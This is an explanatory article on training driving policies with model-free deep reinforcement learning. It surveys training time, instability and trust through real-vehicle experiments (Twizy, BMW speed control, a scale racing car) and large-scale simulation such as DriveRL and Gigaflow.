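# Training time, instability and trust in model-free deep reinforcement learning for real vehicles

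## What it means to learn driving without a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In deep reinforcement learning, the program picks actions using a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The learning is model-free if the program has neither equations nor a learned predictor for how its surroundings respond, and learns only from recorded outcomes.

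For about ten years, researchers have trained networks this way to steer, brake and accelerate cars, mostly in simulation and occasionally on real roads. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Car Path Planning and Control* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason many methods leave out the model: vehicle motion and road conditions are together very complex to describe.

### Lane following as a decision process

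Engineers write the task down as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, commands, rewards and transition probabilities. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) does this for lane following, and presents its car as the first real one driven by deep reinforcement learning. The state was a single forward camera image together with the car's speed and steering angle. The command was a steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and it stopped when the safety driver took over, so the total grew with the distance covered before a takeover. The transition probability, p(s′ | s, a), is the chance of each possible next state s′ given the current state s and the command a. Nobody writes this probability down for a real car, where the tyres, steering motor and road surface determine the next state.

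"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and command. A camera image meets this condition only roughly, but Kendall and colleagues judged it good enough for following a lane. Traffic is harder because sensors don't measure other drivers' intentions, so Aradi (2020), in *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, treats driving as a partially observable Markov decision process.

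A policy, written π, is the function that turns the state into a command. Training adjusts the policy to raise its return, the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Kendall and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) uses 0.99 for a car crossing a simulated intersection in steps of a quarter of a second, so a reward 20 seconds away keeps about 45 per cent of its weight.

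Returns lie in the future, so most methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate them. Its output Q(s, a) is the return to expect after giving command a in state s and following the policy from then on. A correct critic satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

In this equation, the value of a command is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next, averaged (the E) over the states that may follow. Suppose the critic estimates the value of a small steering correction at 40. The car makes the correction and receives a reward of 3, and the critic estimates the value of the policy's next command at 38. With γ at 0.9, the right-hand side is 3 + 0.9 × 38 = 37.2, so the first estimate was 2.8 too high, and training adjusts the critic's weights slightly to reduce that error. Computing the average exactly requires the transition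 probabilities, which a model-free learner never has. It instead uses the one next state that occurred and relies on many repetitions to approximate the average.

### Predicting before the command, or adjusting after it

An engineer who prefers a model could start from the bicycle model, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one. In its simplest form the car moves in the direction of its heading at speed v, and the heading turns at the rate

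(v / L) · tan δ

where L is the distance between the axles and δ the angle of the front wheel. Take a car with axles 2.7 metres apart, driving at 10 metres per second with the front wheel turned by 2 degrees. Its heading changes by 7.4 degrees per second, and after one second it is about 65 centimetres to the side of its old line. A model-based controller runs this arithmetic for many candidate steering sequences, throws out those that leave the lane, picks the best of the rest, sends its first command and starts again a moment later. The predicted path is there for anyone to inspect.

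It is only as good as the equations. The simple version ignores tyre slip and, according to Aradi, gives appropriate results only on dry roads and up to a sideways acceleration of about half that of gravity. Harder cornering requires a dynamic version that includes tyre forces, which takes 10 to 50 times as long to compute.

A model-free learner doesn't predict the car's path. Suppose the car steers 2 degrees to the right, the next images show the verge getting closer, the safety driver takes over and the rewards stop. Training then lowers the critic's estimate for that command in similar images and moves the policy away from it. Kendall and colleagues write that a model-free method can in theory learn any task, whereas a model-based one is limited by its model but tends to need less data.

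A policy trained in a simulator can still be model-free. The simulator is built from the kind of equations that a model-free learner is supposed to lack, but the learner sees only the results of the actions it takes. Xie and Liu trained four methods on one simulated intersection with five vehicles, so the same equations produced the experience for all four. The controlled car chose among nine accelerations. Two of the methods were model-based. At any state, they could compute what each acceleration would lead to without carrying it out, and one of them, rollout classification policy iteration, followed each option through a whole simulated trajectory. The other two, the deep Q-network (DQN) and a variant of the DDPG algorithm described below, were model-free. They carried out one acceleration, recorded the reward and the next state, and could not go back to find out what the other eight would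 have led to.

Their figures also show that whether a method "needs less data" depends on what counts as data. The model-based rollout method came closest to the best possible driving, but it used some 38 billion computed outcomes, while each model-free method carried out about 2.5 million commands and reused them in training. The rollout method therefore used far more data if a computed outcome counts the same as a driven one, but on a real car it doesn't, because a computed outcome takes no road time.

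The rollout method's trained policy was a network with the same hidden layers as the DQN's. Like the DQN, it chose an acceleration in about 0.05 milliseconds without using a model. This matters for the argument about trust because a method that uses a model during training can still produce a network that is just as hard to interpret as one trained without a model.

### DDPG, SAC and PPO

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic. Training adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the Bellman error and the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. This works for continuous commands such as a steering angle. Because the actor always gives the same command for a given state, the algorithm adds random noise to the commands during training to vary them. Kendall and colleagues had to tune that noise carefully, since stronger noise covered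 more situations but was harder for the safety driver to anticipate. DDPG stores its samples (each the state, command, reward and next state for one time step) in a buffer and reuses them many times.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also has the buffer and the critic, but its policy gives a probability distribution over commands and draws one at random. Training maximises the reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the distribution spreads. The bonus discourages the policy from settling too early on one way of driving. SAC commonly trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overrating a command. Chen and colleagues credit the entropy term with broader exploration and more stable learning.

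Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of driving data with the current policy, makes a few updates from it, then discards it and drives again, so it constantly needs new data. Each update raises the probability of commands that turned out better than the critic predicted. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a set amount, typically 20 per cent, in one round. How much this steadies training varies. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026), the share of the lap that DDPG completed fluctuated severely during training, and PPO did only slightly better.

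### Networks that imitate

Many neural networks learn to drive without trial and error. In imitation learning, engineers record what a human driver saw and did, and training adjusts the network until its commands match the recorded ones. This is fast and needs no reward. Its weakness, as *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) explains, is that the network's commands affect what comes next on the road but not during training. A small steering error on the road leads to a position the human driver was never in, where the recordings offer no guidance and the next error may well be larger. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy on the consequences of its own commands, including its mistakes.

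Many developers use imitation to give the network a reasonable start, then refine it with reinforcement learning. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) think reinforcement learning should be used this way, to improve a policy's long-run safety and comfort rather than to teach driving from scratch. Starting with imitation also shortens training, and did so drastically in the experiments reported in *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The complaint about long training therefore applies mainly to policies that start from random weights, though the one about opacity applies equally to policies trained by imitation.

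### Three objections, and one word with two meanings

For years, surveys of the field have objected to long training times. Kuutti and colleagues wrote in 2019 that low sample efficiency makes learning slow and forces developers to rely on long simulations or costly real-world training. In 2020, Aradi reported that an agent might master simple lane keeping in a few hundred attempts, but that one for highway traffic had needed 300,000. Aradi added that testing a single set of training parameters could take hours or days. In 2026, Xu and colleagues wrote that sample inefficiency "remains a central bottleneck".

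People distrust these networks for two reasons. The first is what Kuutti and colleagues call the black box problem. As networks grow more complex, it becomes harder to tell how they arrive at a command, and nobody can test them in every situation they will meet. The second is the lack of proof that they are safe. Aradi found verification and validation unsolved for deep learning in cars, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists verifiable safety guarantees as an open challenge.

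The third objection, instability, is the most muddled, because the word can refer to the vehicle's driving or to the learning process, and these faults need different remedies. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists "inherent training instability" as a limit of reinforcement learning, though its account of the field mostly covers methods that infer a reward from human demonstrations. Kuutti and colleagues, in their table of published controllers, mark one as unstable because it can steer off the road. Chen and colleagues use "stability" both for a vehicle that holds its path and for a learning process that converges.

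Training instability means that policy quality differs widely between runs of the same recipe, or collapses partway through a run. Xie and Liu measured the collapse. For each method they took the best average return during training, subtracted the average over the last ten checkpoints (saved copies of the network), and divided by the size of a near-optimal reference return. Over five seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices of a run, the results were:

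| Method | Uses a model in training | Drop after the peak | Collisions in 20,000 test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout classification policy iteration | yes | 0.004 | 1 |
| Fitted value iteration | yes | 0.356 | 20 |
| DQN | no | 0.105 | 79 |
| DDPG variant | no | 0.946 | 26 |

The DDPG variant was by far the least stable in training, and its drop in performance also varied most from seed to seed. But the model-free DQN maintained its performance better than fitted value iteration, which had the model, so the lack of a model does not by itself explain the instability. Surprisingly, when Xie and Liu tested the best checkpoint of each run, the DDPG variant crashed a third as often as the steadier DQN, which shows that erratic training does not necessarily produce a bad driver. These results come from one simple intersection where the other cars never change speed, and the ranking may not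 hold elsewhere.

Closed-loop instability occurs when the trained policy is driving the car. Each command changes the car's position, which changes the next command, so an oscillation can persist or grow until the car is out of control. In *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one of two trained policies steered so noisily on the real car that its developers judged it unsafe. If a training run collapses, a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or restart with another seed, though this takes more computer time. An oscillation, however, may first appear on the road. Here, "residual instability" means the probability that an oscillation remains after all training and testing.

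## Why training takes so long, and what it costs on a real car

Training a driving policy in simulation can now take a billion samples or more. A car that records ten samples per second would have to drive nonstop for about 3.2 years to collect a billion. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision-Based Autonomous Car Racing Using Deep Imitative Reinforcement Learning*, write that a robot learning without a model may fail "millions of times" before it has a good policy, and may be permanently damaged in the process. But a real car has learned to follow a lane in 15 minutes, mostly because it had less to learn and more help.

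### Noisy gradients and delayed credit

Methods such as PPO improve the policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected return rises fastest. In its simplest form the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J(θ) for the expected return, and Gₜ for the discounted rewards the car collected from step t onwards. ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the command aₜ more likely in the state sₜ. Each command's contribution to the update is therefore weighted by all the rewards that followed it, including those from events it had no influence on. E is an average over all the drives the policy could produce, but the learner has to estimate it from the few that took place.

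Suppose one steering command in a certain bend carries the car 2 metres further, on average, than another before the safety driver takes over. Gusts of wind, patches of shade and random variation in the later commands make the distance vary between attempts, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. After n attempts with each command, the standard error of the difference is 20 · √(2/n) metres. Reducing this to 1 metre, half the true difference, takes 800 attempts with each command. Training doesn't need that many attempts for every command in every state, because the network shares what it learns between similar states. But halving the standard error still takes four times as much driving.

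A critic reduces the noise. Haughn and Inman (2022), in *Autonomous Learning in a Pseudo-Episodic Physical Environment*, trained a controller for a propeller-driven sled on an air track, and in place of the long sum Gₜ they used the error of a one-step prediction:

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

V is the critic's estimate of the return from a state, and δ is positive if the step turned out better than that estimate. δ includes the randomness of only one reward and one transition, so it usually varies much less than a sum of rewards over a whole drive. But errors in the critic carry over to the policy, and those errors are large early in training. DDPG and SAC update the policy by following the critic's gradient, so their noise comes from the data used to train the critic.

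Late rewards slow learning too. If a car sends ten commands per second and the driver has to take over three seconds after a bad turn of the wheel, the car has sent 30 commands in between. The formula counts the lost reward against all of them, and learning which were harmless takes many more drives in which those commands occur without a takeover. A critic trained on the Bellman equation has a similar problem, because each one-step update carries information back only one step. Its estimate has to fall first for the last state before the takeover, then for the state before that, and so on back to the mistake. Kendall and colleagues call this problem credit allocation and expect it to persist however well engineers compress the camera image. Cai and colleagues solved part of it by hand on their 1/20-scale racing car, labelling the half-second of recordings before each collision as leading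 to a crash.

A lower discount factor reduces the problem because later rewards count for less. Puccetti (2023), in *Self-Learning Longitudinal Control for On-Road Vehicles*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), tried values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 on a simulated speed controller, with ten training runs for each. The learned controllers varied more at higher values. Puccetti also occasionally saw controllers diverge at 0.95 and above, so he chose 0.9, even though present and future rewards matter equally in the task.

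### Exploration and discarded experience

A policy learns only about situations its own commands bring about. On the road Kendall and colleagues used, the car travelled an average of 7.35 metres under random commands before the safety driver had to step in, and 22.7 metres when it drove straight ahead. An untrained policy therefore seldom gets far enough to collect the rewards of good driving.

Training needs random noise in the commands, because in Puccetti's simulations learning could fail altogether without it. On hardware, though, the noise is a hazard. Haughn and Inman had their sled take a random action about 10 per cent of the time and added a fixed rule to protect it. The rule overrode the policy and drove the sled inwards whenever it was within 5 centimetres of either end of the track, unless it was already moving back towards the middle at 0.1 metres per second or more.

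Noise also does little to produce the events that matter most in traffic, because small random changes in steering don't make the driver ahead brake. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives sudden lane changes and emergency braking as examples of rare, critical events for which data are costly and risky to collect.

Learning from takeovers also slows down as the policy improves, because a better driver needs fewer takeovers and so receives a weaker training signal, as Kendall and colleagues foresaw. If a policy learns only from takeovers and needs one every 10,000 kilometres, then at 30 km/h it gets one in about 333 hours, or two weeks of driving day and night. A hundred takeovers would take 3.8 years. A hundred cars in parallel could collect them in two weeks, but every car would need safety drivers around the clock for about one takeover each.

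The last cause is how the algorithm uses its samples. PPO estimates its gradient by averaging over drives made with the current policy, so it has to discard drives made with older weights. DDPG and SAC can reuse old samples because they rely on the Bellman equation, which holds whichever policy chose the car's command. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Trajectory Control*, Frauenknecht, Ehlgen and Trimpe (2023) therefore limited their search for data-efficient methods to those that can reuse samples in this way and those that learn a model.

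Simulator results from Li and colleagues fit this account. After each algorithm had trained on a million samples, SAC's policies reached their destination in 73 per cent of test drives and PPO's in 44 per cent. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so sample reuse may not explain the whole gap.

### What a model saves

Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, worked out what it costs to do without a model on a problem simple enough for proofs. The linear quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control theory. The next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus a random disturbance:

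x′ = A x + B u + w

The state x is a list of n numbers, the command u is a list of d numbers, A and B are fixed matrices, and w is the disturbance. The penalty at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a weighted sum of squares that grows with deviations and large commands. For a car keeping its lane, x could contain the sideways offset, the heading error and the rates at which both change, and u could be the steering angle. The best controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix of gains, u = Kx, and an engineer who knows A and B can calculate K directly.

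A model-based learner fits A and B to recorded steps by least squares, then calculates K as though the fit were exact. A model-free learner skips the fit and uses the recorded costs to adjust K by policy gradient. Tu and Recht compared the two in the limit of large amounts of data. They showed that the model-free method can need at least n times as many samples to estimate equally accurately how good a given controller is, which is easier than finding a good one. For finding a good controller, they analysed a family of simple examples and showed that policy gradient needed more samples by several factors of n and d. Subtracting a baseline from the return, the usual way to reduce the noise, did not eliminate the difference.

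A rough explanation for the second result is that each step reveals n numbers, the components of the next state. The model-based learner fits all of them, while policy gradient reduces the step to a single number, its cost. The proofs apply to linear systems, where the fitted model has the right form. They give no estimate of the gap for a car at the limit of its tyres' grip, or for one steering by camera.

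Frauenknecht and colleagues measured the gap for a car, though a simulated one. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, an Audi e-tron had to follow a set path and speed around a model of a test track, with a new command every 100 milliseconds. They compared four methods:

- SAC, the usual model-free choice, with two critics and one update of the networks per new sample.
- REDQ (randomised ensembled double Q-learning), also model-free, with ten critics and 20 updates per new sample. The additional critics keep estimation errors in check, which allows it to get more out of the same data.
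- MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which learns a model of the vehicle and uses it to generate additional, synthetic samples for a SAC learner.
- PETS-MPPI, which learns a model but no policy, and plans every command afresh on that model.

| Method | Learns a model | Steps to near-final quality | Equivalent driving time | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | about 500,000 | 13.9 hours | drives the whole track, but unevenly between runs |
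| REDQ | no | about 50,000 | 1.4 hours | better than SAC |
| MBPO | yes | about 50,000 | 1.4 hours | better than SAC, slightly ahead of REDQ |
| PETS-MPPI | yes | about 5,000 | 8 minutes | lowest return of the four, jerky steering |

The fastest learner used a model and was a hundred times faster than SAC. But REDQ, which has no model, learned about as fast as MBPO and used a tenth of SAC's data. Much of the sample inefficiency attributed to model-free learning therefore comes from its standard algorithms. REDQ replaces data with computation. It made about a million updates from 50,000 samples, twice as many as SAC made from 500,000. On a car, extra computation is easier to provide than extra driving, because a processor can run overnight without a safety driver.

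The comparison makes all four methods look somewhat better than they are. The learner received exact speeds, angles and distances instead of images, and a reward at every step. MBPO and PETS-MPPI also had the geometry of the path built in, so they only had to learn how the vehicle responds. Frauenknecht and colleagues ran each method seven times and plotted the best five, because a few runs of SAC, REDQ and MBPO got stuck at a policy that failed on the second, narrow turn and took a long time to recover.

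### Learning to Drive in a Day

The best-known evidence against the complaint that training takes too long is an experiment by Kendall and colleagues. They used a Renault Twizy, a 500-kilogram two-seat electric car, with motors fitted to its steering and brakes. It drove on 250 metres of private road, using one roof camera to steer. An episode ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. The driving policy started from random weights and learned entirely on the car's own computer.

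Each training episode began with the car in its lane and lasted until the safety driver intervened. The driver then steered the car back to the centre, which took about ten seconds. Meanwhile the computer updated the networks 250 times in about 25 seconds, using 64 stored samples each time and favouring those on which the critic had been most wrong. The safety driver then chose one of four tasks. "Train" ran the policy with noise and updated it, "test" ran it without noise or updates, and "done" ended the session. "Undo" deleted an episode and restored the networks to their state before it. The driver needed "undo" whenever an episode ended for a reason unrelated to the policy's driving, most often because somebody else wanted to use the road, since training would otherwise have treated the stop as a driving error.

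Kendall and colleagues gave the networks raw pixels in one version and compressed images in the other. The compression came from a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces each image to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the original. They trained the autoencoder on the car too, using five episodes of random driving.

The pixel version took 35 episodes and 37 minutes to train, and needed one disengagement in its 250-metre test. The compressed version took 11 episodes and 15 minutes, and needed none. On the same stretch, random commands led to 34 disengagements and driving straight ahead led to 11, so the task did require steering.

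For this small task, the car spent little of the 37 minutes driving. The 35 episodes covered 299 metres in total, which would have taken less than four minutes even at half the speed limit. Most of the time went on updates, resets and whatever else the session involved.

But the result does not refute the objection. The car trained on little more than one length of the road and was tested on the same road, at just above jogging pace and with no other traffic. The experiment did not measure how training time grows once there are junctions, rain and other drivers.

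The training times also leave out work done beforehand. Kendall and colleagues built a simulator of country roads and used it to tune the learning rates, the number of updates per episode, the discount factor and the rule for ending an episode. They call the simulator essential for this. They then used the same settings on the car, adjusting only the noise. The 37 minutes don't include the simulated driving used to test settings that failed.

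Finally, Kendall and colleagues report only the best result for each version. Training runs with the same recipe can end very differently, so a best result is a poor guide to how long the next attempt would take. Reporting only the best results also weakens the comparison between 35 episodes and 11. Compressing the image helped little in the simulator, and they attribute its large effect on the road to the greater visual complexity there. That is plausible, but one reported run per version isn't enough to rule out luck.

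### Learning more from each takeover

In the Twizy experiment, the car stopped receiving rewards when the driver took over, but it did not learn from the driver's steering after that, which showed what it should have done. Li and colleagues at Tianjin University use such corrections in a method called H-DSAC (human-guided distributional soft actor-critic).

H-DSAC has no reward function. When the driver overrides the policy, training moves the critic's estimate for the driver's command towards +1 and for the rejected command towards −1. At steps without a takeover, training applies the Bellman equation without a reward, so a command's value becomes the discounted value of what came next. Repeated updates carry these values back to earlier steps, so commands that tend to lead to a takeover lose value several steps before it happens. The critic is called "distributional" because it estimates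 a spread as well as an average.

Li and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles roads from standard blocks, with a person at a gaming wheel. Training used 20 scenarios and testing used 10 others. The success rate is the share of test drives that reached the destination. The figures after ± are spreads across repeated runs. H-DSAC and PVP had three runs each, and the other methods with a ± figure had five.

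| Method | Samples | Of these, from the human | Collisions in training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | none | 45,120 ± 21,110 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | none | 7,940 ± 3,240 | 0.73 ± 0.13 |
| DSAC (SAC with a distributional critic) | 1,000,000 | none | 7,440 ± 3,590 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
| Behaviour cloning (plain imitation) | 50,000 | all | – | 0 ± 0 |
| CQL (reinforcement learning from recordings) | 50,000 | all | – | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
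| HG-DAgger (imitates corrections) | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 0.30 |
| IWR (imitates corrections, weighted) | 50,000 | 37,100 | 49 | 0.70 |
| PVP (same labels, ordinary critic) | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 ± 3 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 ± 5 | 0.83 ± 0.05 |

H-DSAC clearly needs less data. It matched or beat the unaided methods with a twentieth of their samples, and had about 12 times fewer collisions per step than SAC. Its lead in success rate is less certain, because its three-point advantage over PVP is smaller than its own spread across three runs, and even DSAC's range overlaps with H-DSAC's. Most of the benefit seems to come from the labels, which PVP already had. All the learned policies fell well short of the human driver, who reached the destination in 97 per cent of drives. Training also relied heavily on the driver, who supplied about 30 per cent of the steps.

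Li and colleagues then used the same method to train a full-sized unmanned vehicle on campus roads among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. They set the training at 100,000 steps, at ten steps per second, and reported that this took roughly two hours, though at that rate it would take about two hours and 47 minutes. For the first 10,000 steps the vehicle moved almost at random and the driver took over constantly. It then began to drive straight, but its speed still fluctuated. Takeovers jumped again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers added more pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and fell back by 60,000. By 80,000 steps the vehicle completed the route without help, and it later completed a second route it had not trained on.

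This is a much harder task than 250 metres of empty road, but the policy had much less to learn because other software had already located the vehicle, detected the obstacles and converted them into 240 distance readings. The policy also received the vehicle's offset from the lane centre, the next 30 checkpoints of the route and instructions such as "turn left". Li and colleagues describe only one training run on the road, so there is no spread to compare with those in the simulator table.

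### Resetting the car without a person

Someone has to put the vehicle back after each failure, and over hundreds of episodes this can take more of a person's time than any other task. Haughn and Inman removed the need for a person by alternating training episodes with periods of random movement, which left the sled in a new starting position each time. They used those periods for further updates, so the time and the wear on the equipment were not wasted.

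*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) automates recovery from collisions for a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car learns to lap an indoor track bounded by hoses, at up to 3 metres per second on a very slippery floor. After a collision, a conventional controller based on the bicycle model backs the car away from the wall at low speed, where that model is accurate enough, and then the learned policy takes over again. People only place the car on the track and change its batteries.

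Automatic recovery exposes an error in the usual way of training the critic. Most methods treat a collision as the end of the episode and set the value of everything after it to zero. If the car is driving again two seconds later, that estimate is far too low. ReBound treats the collision and the recovery as one long step and trains the critic towards

y = r + γᴸ · max Q(s′, a′)

where L is the number of time steps until the policy is back in control, s′ is the state after recovery, and the maximum is over the commands a′ available there. The reward r still contains a penalty for the crash itself. In simulation a recovery took 38 steps on average, which makes L equal to 39. With γ at 0.99, the critic then keeps 68 per cent of the later value, where the usual rule keeps nothing. A third possibility is to count the recovery as a single step and keep 99 per cent, but in the simulations this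 made the car reckless, and every one of its test drives ended in a collision. ReBound also subtracts a running average from the rewards to steady the critic, and without that its results were much worse.

On the real track, Honda and colleagues trained for up to 900 episodes of at most 500 steps each, which is at most about six hours of driving by the policy at 20 steps per second. The trained car averaged 2 metres per second, compared with 1.36 for the same learner with the usual rule and 0.4 for a purely model-based controller.

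These figures come from one training run per method, and the returns varied widely between starting positions (68 ± 56). Honda and colleagues then moved the trained car to a 40-metre circuit for up to 600 more episodes. It covered 20.5 ± 20.8 metres per test drive, or about half a lap.

ReBound is not purely model-free either, because its underlying learner, TD-MPC2, plans a few steps ahead with a learned model. Honda and colleagues chose TD-MPC2 over SAC because it had learned more stably in early trials on the vehicle. With SAC in simulation, ReBound's new target raised the return on two tracks and lowered it on the third. Several earlier projects trained small cars directly on the track, some with a conventional controller supervising the car or returning it to its path. According to Honda and colleagues, all of these projects needed the car's position, but ReBound does not.

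### Tuning a speed controller in minutes

Puccetti's work at KIT starts from the needs of a carmaker. Engineers tune the speed controller of a driver assistance system by hand for each new model, and learning is only worthwhile if it finishes within minutes. The test vehicle was a BMW 740Li, loaded to nearly its permitted weight of 2,445 kg. It drove at about 20 km/h in second gear on a mostly level, straight road 1.4 km long. The target speed moved up and down by 1 km/h every 1.5 seconds, and the computer added random accelerations of up to 0.5 m/s², so that there was always something to learn from.

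Puccetti compared a model-free actor-critic method with a model-based one, running each twice. The model-free method settled after about two minutes and the model-based one after about five. Puccetti had limited the size of the model-based updates more strictly to keep them stable, so the difference is not evidence that model-free learning is faster. Both methods reached a value of about 0.5, which an expert engineer had also chosen by hand, and then kept drifting between 0.4 and 0.55.

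That value is the entire learned feedback controller, a single gain that converts an error in speed into a commanded acceleration, whereas a deep network has thousands of weights or more. The critic was also small, with a structure chosen to suit the task. A few minutes of noisy data are enough to learn so few parameters. Puccetti repeated the training at 10 and 30 km/h and on a course with tight turns and slopes of up to 16 per cent, and concludes that the methods cope with such conditions.

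Reinforcement learning had already succeeded while driving a real vehicle, the Twizy, five years before this work, which Puccetti believed was the first to do so. Kendall and colleagues cite a still earlier example from 2007, *Learning to Drive a Real Car in 20 Minutes* by Riedmiller and others, in which a car learned to follow a path given by satellite positioning.

The experiments on vehicles compare as follows:

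| Experiment | Task | Vehicle | Experience on the vehicle | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | follow a lane by camera on 250 m of private road, up to 10 km/h | Renault Twizy, 500 kg | 35 episodes in 37 minutes from pixels; 11 in 15 minutes from compressed images | safety driver ends and resets every episode; settings tuned beforehand in simulation |
| Li and colleagues | follow a campus route among pedestrians and traffic, with obstacles already detected | full-sized unmanned vehicle | 100,000 steps, 2 to 3 hours | driver supervises throughout and demonstrates corrections |
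| Honda and colleagues | lap an indoor track quickly, up to 3 m/s | 1/10-scale car | up to 900 episodes, at most about 6 hours | placing the car and changing batteries |
| Puccetti | hold a varying target speed near 20 km/h | BMW 740Li, up to 2,445 kg | about 2 minutes model-free, 5 model-based | driver steers, turns the car round and brings it up to speed |

The controller with one adjustable number had the shortest training time in the table, and the policy that handled traffic had the most help from other software and its driver. The highest driving speed during training on a full-sized vehicle was about 30 km/h, in Puccetti's additional runs. None of the experiments trained a network on a real car for motorway speeds or dense city traffic, where a single mistake during exploration could injure someone.

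## Moving the training into simulation

A simulated car can crash thousands of times an hour without hurting anyone, and nobody has to reset it by hand. Developers therefore usually train policies for traffic or tight manoeuvres in a simulator, then copy the trained network to the vehicle.

*Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Folkers, Rick and Büskens, 2019) is an early example of training a policy in simulation for a full-size research car. The car had to explore a car park with sharp turns and narrow gaps between parked cars by itself. Other software supplied a target position and a coarse grid of the free space, so the policy had no raw sensor data to interpret. The policy chose an acceleration and a rate at which to turn the front wheels ten times a second. The simulator calculated the car's motion with the bicycle model, which is accurate enough at the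 permitted speeds of up to 12 km/h.

Training alternated between 16,384 steps of simulated driving and 16 PPO updates. Each round took 150 seconds and a policy needed at most 350 rounds, so training finished in under 15 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). In that time the policy drove up to 5.7 million steps, or 6.6 days of simulated driving, about 11 times faster than real time.

Folkers and colleagues trained one policy to drive to a target and another to stop there, since a network with random weights almost never makes an exact stop by chance. For the same reason, the reward at first depended mainly on getting close to the target, and they later added terms for speed and small steering angles. Leaving parked cars out of the simulation shortened training to between five and nine hours. In 10,000 simulated test tasks that did include parked cars, the resulting policies did about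 as well as policies trained with parked cars. The networks then drove the real car around a car park, on the assumption that all other vehicles stood still.

### Centuries of driving in a day

Newer systems run thousands of simulated worlds at once. The carmaker Xiaomi describes one of them, DriveRL, in *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from September 2026. Its training repeats four steps:

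1. Fill the worlds. Each of 96 GPUs holds 2,048 worlds, which makes 196,608 in total. Every world starts from one of 922,703 traffic scenes in nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives.
2. Reduce each world to numbers. The policy receives the recent positions and speeds of up to 96 road users, up to 256 short pieces of the map, and two goal points. The simulator doesn't have to draw an image.
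3. Drive all the worlds together. Each GPU stacks its 2,048 observations into one array and passes them through the policy in a single operation, which returns 2,048 commands. It then moves all the cars with the bicycle model and calculates their rewards in the same way. It does this 110 times, for 22 seconds of driving per world.
4. Update the policy. Each GPU now has 225,280 samples. PPO goes through them four times in batches of 20,480, and the next round starts with the new weights.

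One round takes about 32 seconds and produces up to 50 days of simulated driving. After 2,400 rounds, or 21 hours, the simulation has produced about 52 billion samples, equivalent to about 329 years of driving.

The algorithm still needs as many samples as before, but simulation generates them so quickly that this hardly matters. PPO discards old data, which is a serious handicap on a real car but only a minor one in simulation. Averaging over 21 million samples per round also removes much of the noise in the gradient.

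A simulator's speed depends on keeping the simulated world simple. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that PufferDrive, an open-source simulator that represents traffic as boxes and lines, runs roughly 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan's own simulator.

### Gigaflow and the problem of who drives the other cars

The other cars in a simulated world need drivers too. Replaying recorded traffic is the easiest option, but a recorded driver doesn't brake when the learning car pulls out in front. Many simulators therefore use the intelligent driver model (IDM), a rule that sets each car's acceleration:

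dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)² ]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it aims for, s the gap to the car ahead, d the gap it should keep, and a its maximum acceleration. The exponent δ sets how gradually it approaches v₀. An IDM car accelerates on an open road and brakes when the gap gets too small. It also stays in its lane and drives much like every other IDM car, so a policy can learn to exploit it.

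In self-play, copies of the learning policy control the other cars. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and every vehicle contributes samples. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and others, 2025) presented Gigaflow, which uses self-play on a large scale. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, its training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. One car driving nonstop at 50 km/h would take about 3,650 years to cover that distance.

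Gigaflow varied the reward weights from vehicle to vehicle and gave them to the policy as inputs, so that the simulated drivers would not all behave alike. One network could then drive cautiously in one car and aggressively in another.

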